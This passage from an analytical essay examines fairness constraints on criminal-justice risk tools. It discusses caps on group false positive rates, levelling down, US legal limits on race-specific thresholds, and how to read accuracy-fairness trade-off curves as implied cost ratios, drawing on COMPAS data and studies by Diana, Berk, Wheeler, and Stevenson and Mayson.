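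Many of the victims may belong to group A. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that victims of violent crime usually know the offender and that most violent crime occurs between people of the same race. If so, a cap meant to protect a group can shift harm from its wrongly flagged members to its crime victims. This is also part of their case for a single threshold. When the harms and benefits of detention stay within each community and are the same for everyone, the threshold that is best for society is also best for each community.

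The assumption that detention does equal harm in every case can be challenged. Detaining a parent who is a child's only caregiver does more harm than detaining someone without children. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining Black defendants might do more harm to society than detaining white defendants, which could justify a separate threshold. A community that has already lost many people to jail may suffer more from each further detention. Stevenson and Mayson found that crime victims rated jail about as harshly as others did, which is some evidence that victims would not automatically oppose a higher threshold.

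Flagging a missed reoffender would not always have prevented a crime. Many rearrests are for minor offences. Pretrial detention prevents crime outside jail only while it lasts, and Corbett-Davies and Goel mention that it may make later offending more likely. Still, some of the ninety people would do serious harm. An agency that defends its cap by citing the number of false flags avoided should also report how many more reoffenders the cap causes it to miss in each group, counting violent offences separately.

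### Levelling down

Philosophers call it levelling down when equality is pursued by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Requiring equal error rates can lead to this, because an agency can meet the requirement by making more mistakes about the better-off group. Diana and colleagues found an example in bicycle rental data grouped by season. Moving from the minimax model to equal errors raised the error in winter and autumn without lowering it in spring or summer. They think such a result would be hard to defend in a tool that predicts which children are at risk of abuse, since most of the families involved may be disadvantaged and the extra mistakes would not redistribute from rich to poor.

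In Diana and colleagues' COMPAS experiment, requiring equal error across groups raised even the worst-off group's error, from about 32.5 percent to between 38 and 39 percent. They explain that once that group's error had reached its minimum, the groups could be made equal only by raising the other groups' errors, and the only model that achieved this was worse for every group.

That explanation accounts for a rise to 32.5 percent better than for a rise to 39. Diana and colleagues note that one can build an equal-error rule by starting from the minimax model and deliberately adding mistakes in the groups with lower error rates. In principle, this would equalise the COMPAS errors at about 32.5 percent. But this would require randomly reversing some correct predictions for particular combinations of race and sex, which the simple classifiers in the experiment could not do. So the further rise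 of about six points probably comes from the limits of those classifiers or of the training method, rather than from the equal-error requirement itself.

*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) reports a similar effect in artificial data. Training a model to have similar false discovery rates (the share of flags that turn out wrong) in two groups raised the rate in both.

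A cap avoids this form of levelling down on any dataset. A rule that gives every group a false positive rate of 30 percent also meets a cap of 30 percent, so the most accurate rule under that cap must have a population error at least as low, and it gives no group a higher false positive rate. In the example, requiring equal rates more than doubles group B's false positive rate and raises population error, while a cap of 30 percent does neither. The wording of a law can therefore matter a great deal. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial tools to have equal error rates across groups. That requirement never became law, but an agency could have met it by wrongly flagging more people, which would never help it meet a cap.

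If a group is worse off when its total error rises, the cap is still partly open to the levelling-down objection. Suppose the cap is 0.10 and both groups must share a threshold. The threshold has to be high enough for group A to meet the cap, which raises group B's total error from 28 to 31 percent. With separate thresholds, group B's total error would rise only to 29 percent, and group A would do just as well. The higher shared threshold does help non-reoffenders in group B, whose false positive rate falls to 3 percent, but it also means that more of the group's reoffenders are missed. Whether group B has been levelled down depends on how one weighs these two effects.

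### Separate thresholds in US law

Separate thresholds by race would be hard to defend in a US court. When a government body classifies people by race, the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause normally requires strict scrutiny, which means the policy must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected courts to apply that test to a rule that releases a Black defendant and detains an equally risky white one. Such a rule became less likely to pass after the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in *SFFA v. Harvard* in 2023. Sex-specific tools are easier to defend because courts apply a less demanding test to sex. Wisconsin's supreme court accepted one in *State v. Loomis* in 2016, although it did not rule on equal protection. It has also become harder to challenge a single threshold because it burdens one race more. The Constitution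 forbids only intentional discrimination, so such a challenge needs a statute or regulation that covers disparate impact, meaning unjustified harm to a group regardless of intent. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations for recipients of its funding, which include many police forces and courts. The order cannot repeal federal statutes or state laws, and Illinois and California have broader disparate-impact laws. For an agency that wants a cap in 2026, a single threshold high enough to meet the cap in every group is legally safer than separate thresholds. A court might object even to MinimaxFairRelaxed, which needs race only during training.

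## Reading the curve and choosing an operating point

An agency that has a trade-off curve still has to pick a cap. To do that, it needs to know how many more reoffenders the tool would miss for each false flag avoided. Anyone with the curve and the counts for each group can calculate this.

### From rates to people

The first step is to mark the two ends of the curve. In the two-group example, the overall error is 0.448 when the rule flags nobody and 0.292 with no cap, where group A's false positive rate is 0.30. The difference is 156 mistakes per 1,000 people. At a cap of 0.05, the best rule avoids 71 of them, a little under half.

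The next step is to discard any rule if another is better on one axis and no worse on the other. This removes the most accurate rule with equal false positive rates, because its worst rate is 0.30, the same as with no requirement, while its error is higher (0.307 versus 0.292).

Published methods can fail this check too. Wilms and Heitz examined a published training method that trades accuracy against the gap between two groups' selection rates, using census data on who earns more than $50,000. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression, tried 10,000 pairs of group thresholds and kept the pairs that no other pair beat. Their curve was clearly better than the published method's. Their thresholds could depend on a person's group, which the published method could not use, but that does not explain the whole difference. The thresholds also gave better results at the most accurate point, where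 both groups should have a threshold of 0.5 and knowing the group does not help.

The third step is to convert the rates into numbers of people. These are the counts per 1,000 people in the example, and the last figure in each row is the change from the row above.

| Cap (γ) | People flagged | False flags | Missed reoffenders | Extra misses per false flag spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 400 | 122 | 170 | – |
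| 0.10 | 233 | 55 | 270 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 127 | 28 | 349 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 448 | 3.6 |

As the cap tightens from 0.30 to 0.10, everyone who loses a flag has a 0.6 risk of reoffending. Of every ten such people, four would not have reoffended and six would, so each false flag removed adds 1.5 misses. Further down the table, the people losing their flags mostly have a risk of 0.8, and the number of misses added per false flag removed approaches 4.

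Counting false flags and misses separately can also justify restoring a rule that the second step discarded. At a cap of 0.10, a single threshold for both groups has a higher error than separate thresholds (0.334 against 0.325), but it wrongly flags 38 people instead of 55 and produces 26 more misses. Someone who thinks a false flag does twice as much harm as a miss should prefer the single threshold.

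In *Setting the threshold for bail decisions*, Wheeler ranks just under 3,000 defendants from ProPublica's data by predicted risk and plots the number detained against the number of crimes expected from those released. Detaining nobody gives about 1,200 expected crimes. Limiting expected crimes to 200 means detaining 1,500 people, everyone with a predicted risk above 36 percent. He warns that his model overestimates the number of crimes. A city council could still debate a graph like this without knowing what a false positive rate is.

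### The slope as a price

The slope of the trade-off curve is the rate at which error falls as the cap loosens. Suppose group A's cap rises by one percentage point. The rule can then wrongly flag 3 more of the group's 300 non-reoffenders. If the next people to be flagged have a 0.6 risk of reoffending, those 3 false flags come with 4.5 correct ones, so the rule makes 1.5 fewer mistakes per 1,000 people. Error falls by 0.0015 when the cap rises by 0.01, so the slope is 0.15.

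In general, each group whose rate is at the cap contributes

λ_k = P(no reoffence and group k) × (t/(1 − t) − 1)

where t is the group's threshold, meaning the risk of the last person flagged. Among people at the threshold there are t/(1 − t) reoffenders for every non-reoffender. Subtracting 1 accounts for the false flag, which is itself a mistake. For group A the formula gives 0.3 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.15 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.3 × (4 − 1) = 0.9 at 0.8. For group B at 0.6 it gives 0.126, the value around which the training algorithm's multiplier for that group hovered. The slope of the whole curve is the sum of these contributions.

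| Cap between | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | λ for A | λ for B | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.032 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 1.66 |
| 0.032 and 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 1.03 |
| 0.10 and 0.127 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.127 and 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The quantity t/(1 − t) is the implied cost ratio, the number of misses that the rule treats as equal in harm to one false flag. A threshold of 0.5 implies a ratio of 1, 0.6 implies 1.5, and 0.8 implies 4.

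The slope alone can mislead because it also depends on the size of the group. A hypothetical third group with only 30 non-reoffenders per 1,000 people and a threshold of 0.8 would add 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 to the slope, less than group A adds at a threshold of 0.6. Yet each false flag spared in the third group would add 4 misses, compared with 1.5 in group A. The curve can therefore be flat even when a small group has many misses per false flag spared, which is a reason to publish this ratio for every group.

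### One cap, two prices

At a cap of 0.05, the implied cost ratio is 4 in group A and 1.5 in group B. The rule flags some people in group B with a risk of 0.6 while leaving half the people in group A with a risk of 0.8 unflagged. It makes 27.6 false flags and catches 99 reoffenders. Flagging only people with a risk of 0.8, from either group, would catch 110 reoffenders with the same number of false flags, but group A's false positive rate would be 6.5 percent, above the cap.

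Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, say that cost ratios should ideally be the same for Black and white people, because the algorithm then makes the same trade-off for both. They note that some would call different ratios "differential treatment". This objection has force for both defendants and the public. A ratio of 1.5 for group B gives a non-reoffender in that group less protection than an equally risky one in group A, and a ratio of 4 for group A exposes that group's neighbours to more crime.

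Unequal ratios can be defended because the cap is meant to limit how heavily false flags fall on any one group, not to weigh individual errors. A group in which more people have risky-looking records needs a higher threshold to stay under the cap. But this only justifies some difference between the ratios, and choosing a cap of 0.05 doesn't show that 4 and 1.5 are the right numbers. An agency that can't defend the difference could use one threshold for everyone, which can be justified separately as equal treatment, and accept the higher error.

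The conflict disappears when the cap is exactly 0.10. The rule then flags everyone in group A at 0.8 and nobody at 0.6, which is optimal for any ratio from 1.5 to 4. That range includes group B's ratio of 1.5, so the same ratio justifies the rule for both groups.

### Equal weights and unequal harms

The case for a cap is that a false positive is worse than a false negative, but Diana and colleagues minimise overall error, which counts both equally. In any group whose false positive rate is already below the cap, the rule therefore still treats the two mistakes as equally bad. With a cap of 0.20 in the example, it flags everyone in group B with a risk above 0.5, the threshold that follows from weighting both mistakes the same.

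Most software behaves this way unless the developer changes the weights. Berk (2011), in *Balancing the Costs of Forecasting Errors in Parole Decisions*, objects that parole research has nearly always treated the two mistakes symmetrically, which builds the assumption into the forecasts. The direct remedy is to minimise a weighted error,

w × false flags + misses

where w is the harm of a false flag measured in misses. The best rule then flags everyone whose risk is above w/(1 + w), in every group.

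With w = 2, the threshold is two thirds, so the rule flags only people at 0.8. It makes 38 false flags and 296 misses, for a weighted total of 372. The best rule under a cap of 0.10 makes 55 false flags and 270 misses, for a weighted total of 381. Both rules have the same false positive rate in the worst group. So someone who believes a false flag is twice as bad as a miss gets a worse result from the cap, even though the capped rule has a lower population error.

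A cap and a weight give the same rule if all groups share one threshold, since every threshold corresponds to some weight. With separate thresholds, they agree only if each group has its own weight, equal to t/(1 − t) for that group's threshold t. MinimaxFairRelaxed finds such weights during training. A single weight reproduces a cap only if the groups' values of t/(1 − t) are compatible, as they are at a cap of 0.10.

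An agency can also use both. It puts its judgement about harm into w and keeps the cap as a limit on any group's burden, which gives

threshold for group g = max(w/(1 + w), t_g(γ))

where t_g(γ) is again the threshold that brings the group's rate to γ. In the example with w = 2, a cap of 0.10 or more changes nothing and a cap of 0.05 affects only group A. This seems the most coherent arrangement for someone who holds both beliefs, that false flags are worse and that no group should bear too many of them. Its drawback is that people have to agree on w, and a cap appeals partly because it lets them avoid that argument.

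### A bend is not a stopping rule

In the example, the curve bends sharply at a cap of 0.10. Each percentage point cut from the cap adds 0.28 percentage points of overall error between 0.127 and 0.10, and 1.03 below 0.10. The bend makes 0.10 an appealing place to set the cap.

The curve bends at 0.10 because at that rate the rule has flagged everyone in group A at 0.8, and the next people it would flag are at 0.6. If the records had distinguished more levels of risk, the bend would have been gentler. The bend does not measure how much harm a false flag does. Someone who considers a false flag as bad as five misses should flag nobody, since flagging even the people at 0.8 produces only four correct flags for each false one.

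However, a corner in the curve has the advantage that people can agree on the cap even if they disagree a good deal about how much weight to give the worst group's false positive rate. Suppose an agency minimises population error plus μ times that rate. It will choose the corner at 0.10 for any μ between 0.28 and 1.03. With μ at 0.2 the best cap is 0.127, and with μ at 1.2 it is 0.032.

A smooth curve has no corner, and where it seems to bend depends on how the axes are scaled. Picking the point where the slope is 1 would not help, because it treats one percentage point of group A's false positive rate (3 people in the example) as equal to one percentage point of population error (10 people).

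### What a flag sets in motion

The right cost ratio depends first on what happens to a flagged person. Philadelphia's probation and parole department wanted to predict which of the people it supervised would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, asked the department's officials how serious each kind of mistake was. When pressed for a number, the officials rated a missed case about ten times as bad as a false flag, which implies a cost ratio of 0.1 and a threshold of 9 percent.

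The officials' reason was that a flag brought closer supervision and more services, which might be a good idea anyway for people likely to commit other serious crimes. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees*, a digest of the study, adds that the special unit would have to be evaluated to know whether it reduced homicides. If the unit prevented only one in five of the murders its clients would have committed, a correct flag would avoid a fifth as much harm as if it prevented them all, and a ratio of ten to one would become two to one.

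Officials responsible for arraignments, where a flag can lead to detention, provisionally chose a one-to-one ratio for the tool that Berk and Elzarka built from 300,000 cases. The contrast is consistent with the idea that officials set the ratio according to the consequences of a flag, but the predicted outcomes also differ. The arraignment tool predicted any new arrest, with violent ones as a separate category, and failing to flag someone who later shoplifts is less serious than failing to flag someone who later commits murder.

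Both numbers also need care because "ratio" has two meanings here. Berk and Elzarka define the cost ratio by counting mistakes. If a tool makes 500 misses and 250 false flags, they say that one false flag is worth two misses. In a reply to the Philadelphia study, *The use of cost information when defining critical values for prediction*, Seed (2009) points out that a ratio of mistakes is not a ratio of harms. The two differ in the two-group example, where a cap of 0.05 gives more than twelve misses for each false flag, while the implied cost ratios are 4 and 1.5.

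Seed also checked the murder forecasts against the officials' own figure, which counts a miss as ten false flags. In the test data, the tool missed 198 of the 348 people who faced a charge and wrongly flagged 2,193 others, for a total harm of 1,980 + 2,193 = 4,173. Flagging nobody would have given a total of 3,480. Only about 6 percent of the flagged people faced a charge, below the 9 percent needed for flagging to reduce total harm at that ratio. The tool would do as well as flagging nobody if a miss counted as roughly fifteen false flags. Seed did not recommend flagging nobody, and suggested that ten might be too low.

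Criminal law favors the opposite weighting. Under Blackstone's maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as a ratio of harms, this implies a threshold of 91 percent. Ordinary people seem to share some of that concern. Bystranowski and Hannikainen (2023) ran three experiments with 2,492 participants on attitudes to laws that punish conduct associated with a crime rather than the crime itself. Support depended mainly on how often such a law would convict the innocent. Those experiments concern convictions, so they are weak evidence about supervision or bail.

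### Detention harms everyone it holds

For bail, the false positive is not the only person harmed. Wheeler argues that lost wages, lost jobs and damage to health fall on everyone detained, including those who would have reoffended. The harm of a miss is therefore the harm of the crime minus the harm of the detention that would have prevented it:

implied cost ratio = harm of detention / (harm of the crime − harm of detention)

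In his illustration, a crime costs society $10,000 and ninety days of detention cost $4,700, so detention is worth its cost only when the risk of a crime exceeds 47 percent. The ratio of the cost of a false positive to that of a false negative is then 0.89. He leaves out the harm to the detained person. If that harm cost $3,000, the threshold would be 77 percent and the ratio about 3.3.

The survey by Stevenson and Mayson estimates the missing harm without using dollars. Its median respondent considered a month in jail as bad as an aggravated assault. If that is right, detaining someone for a month does as much harm as it avoids when it prevents one assault. The denominator in the formula is then zero, so no finite ratio and no threshold below certainty justifies the detention.

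| Source of the figure | What a flag leads to | One false flag equals | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia officials | Supervision and services | 0.1 misses | 9% |
| Wheeler's illustration | 90 days in jail | 0.89 misses | 47% |
| Blackstone's maxim | Conviction | 10 misses | 91% |
| Stevenson and Mayson's median respondent | A month in jail, to prevent one assault | No finite number | 100% |

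Stevenson and Mayson argue that American law does not let a court avoid this result by giving less weight to the defendant's suffering, because the state may not punish people before trial. They suspect that courts discount the suffering anyway. In COMPAS's highest risk group, where the monthly chance of violent rearrest is 2.5 percent, a month in jail prevents as much harm as it causes only if a court gives the defendant's suffering a fortieth of the weight the median respondent gave it.

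How much a defendant's interests should count is the central disagreement about bail. Many people think that someone credibly accused of a threat has a weaker claim than the person threatened, and Stevenson and Mayson concede that this intuition is strong. Estimates that a missed reoffender is 2.6 to 15 times as bad as a false flag are hard to reconcile with the survey unless detention is short, the crime is grave or the defendant's interests count for less. Detention may also do less good than the formula assumes. *Research roundup* (Nam-Sonenstein, 2024), a review on an advocacy group's site, cites research that even brief jail stays increase crime and reduce court attendance, the opposite of their intended effects.

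### Weighting fairness and accuracy on the COMPAS data

Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that an agency that cares about several measures of fairness and accuracy should rate a tool by a weighted sum. The agency turns each measure into a utility, a number for how good that result is, then multiplies each utility by a weight and adds the results. The argument relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Kinney holds that if two gambles are equally good on average by every measure the agency cares about, the agency should be indifferent between them, and that only a weighted sum guarantees this.

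Critics of that principle object that one of the gambles might risk a terrible result on a single measure. Kinney answers that this risk matters when the utilities represent people's welfare, but not when they represent measures like accuracy. His answer is less convincing for a group's false positive rate, which measures a burden on particular people. His framework can still approximate a cap with a utility that drops steeply once the rate exceeds γ.

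Kinney tried the method on 7,212 people in the Broward data, with two measures of accuracy and one of fairness. The fairness measure was the gap between Black defendants and everyone else in average predicted risk among people who did not reoffend. The averages were nearly 44 percent and 29 percent. (He calls these false negatives because he defines a positive prediction as one that someone will not reoffend.) He first set each utility to 1 divided by the distance from a perfect result. COMPAS then scored 6.90 for fairness and 2.18 and 1.35 for accuracy, so its highest rating came from someone who cared only about fairness. When he used the logarithm of that number for fairness, the fairness score fell to 1.93, and the highest rating came from someone who cared only about accuracy.

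The verdict changed even though the data were the same both times, because the three measures have different scales and the data don't determine how to convert between them. Kinney cautions that the total means little for a single tool but is useful for comparing several, and he leaves the weights to deliberation. Counting false flags and misses avoids part of the problem, since both are numbers of people, but someone still has to decide how many false flags are as bad as one miss.

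### Who should choose

Berk and colleagues say that the users of a forecast usually decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error. In Philadelphia that was the department, which has its own stake in the answer. They explain that homicides dominate local debate and largely determine how the public and the media judge the department. A murder by someone under its supervision is a scandal, but no attention goes to a person who has to report to a probation officer more often than necessary. The ten-to-one ratio may partly reflect the department's exposure to public criticism.

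Berk and Elzarka suggest that a wider body choose the operating point, such as a city council, a commission, or a committee on which the affected groups have seats. They want a tool that enough of these people can accept, and claim no deeper justification for it. Developers should not make this choice by default. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) argues that technical definitions of fairness already contain moral choices, and finds that some constraints meant to increase fairness leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

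The people choosing the cap should see counts for each group, and ideally should discuss the ratio before seeing which cap it leads to. Otherwise they may settle on a familiar round number like 5 percent and learn afterwards what it implies. People who have been jailed and people who have been victims of crime should both take part. Their answers in Stevenson and Mayson's survey were close to everyone else's, so the discussion may be less polarised than expected.

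The decision also needs reviewing, but detention makes that difficult. Wheeler points out that an agency never learns whether a detained person would have reoffended, so it can't count its false positives, though it can count the people it released who reoffended. He thinks this nearly rules out the false positive rate as a goal for bail policy. A court can still check a cap on past records, or on people whom judges release despite a flag, though those people aren't a random sample of everyone flagged. If a flag leads to services instead of detention, the agency can still observe whether the person reoffends, though the services may affect that outcome.

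### The 5 percent point on the COMPAS curve

Diana and colleagues use a cap of 0.05 on the COMPAS data as an example of a false positive rate someone might find acceptable. The error at that cap is 0.39, compared with 0.44 when nobody is flagged and about 0.32 with no cap. The cap passes the second step because choosing randomly between those two extremes would do worse.

The published curve has no counts, so converting it to numbers of people takes two assumptions. We assume that every group's false positive rate is exactly 5 percent under the cap, and that the uncapped classifier wrongly flagged a quarter of all non-reoffenders, somewhat below the 37 percent in its worst group. The last two columns keep the same error rates but use the corrected base rate of 36 percent.

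| Per 1,000 people | False flags | Misses | False flags, corrected | Misses, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 140 | 180 | 160 | 148 |
| Cap of 0.05 | 28 | 362 | 32 | 297 |
| Nobody flagged | 0 | 440 | 0 | 362 |

In the published file, moving from no cap to a cap of 0.05 spares 112 people a false flag and misses 182 more reoffenders, or 1.6 additional misses per false flag avoided. Lowering the cap to zero would spare another 28 people and miss another 78 reoffenders, a ratio of 2.8. An agency that stops at 0.05 is therefore treating one false flag as being as bad as 1.6 to 2.8 misses. With the corrected base rate, the range is 1.2 to 2.0. These ratios are averages over wide steps, and those for particular races or for men and women could be quite different. A real agency would also need to aim below 5 percent to leave a safety margin.

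The range is narrow compared with how widely people disagree about the harm of each mistake. A bail court that accepted the median answer in Stevenson and Mayson's survey would flag nobody. A probation office that used flags to offer services, and weighed false flags against misses as the Philadelphia officials did, would flag anyone with a risk above 9 percent and far exceed the cap. A cap of 5 percent suits an agency that thinks a false flag is worse than a miss, but not much more than twice as bad.
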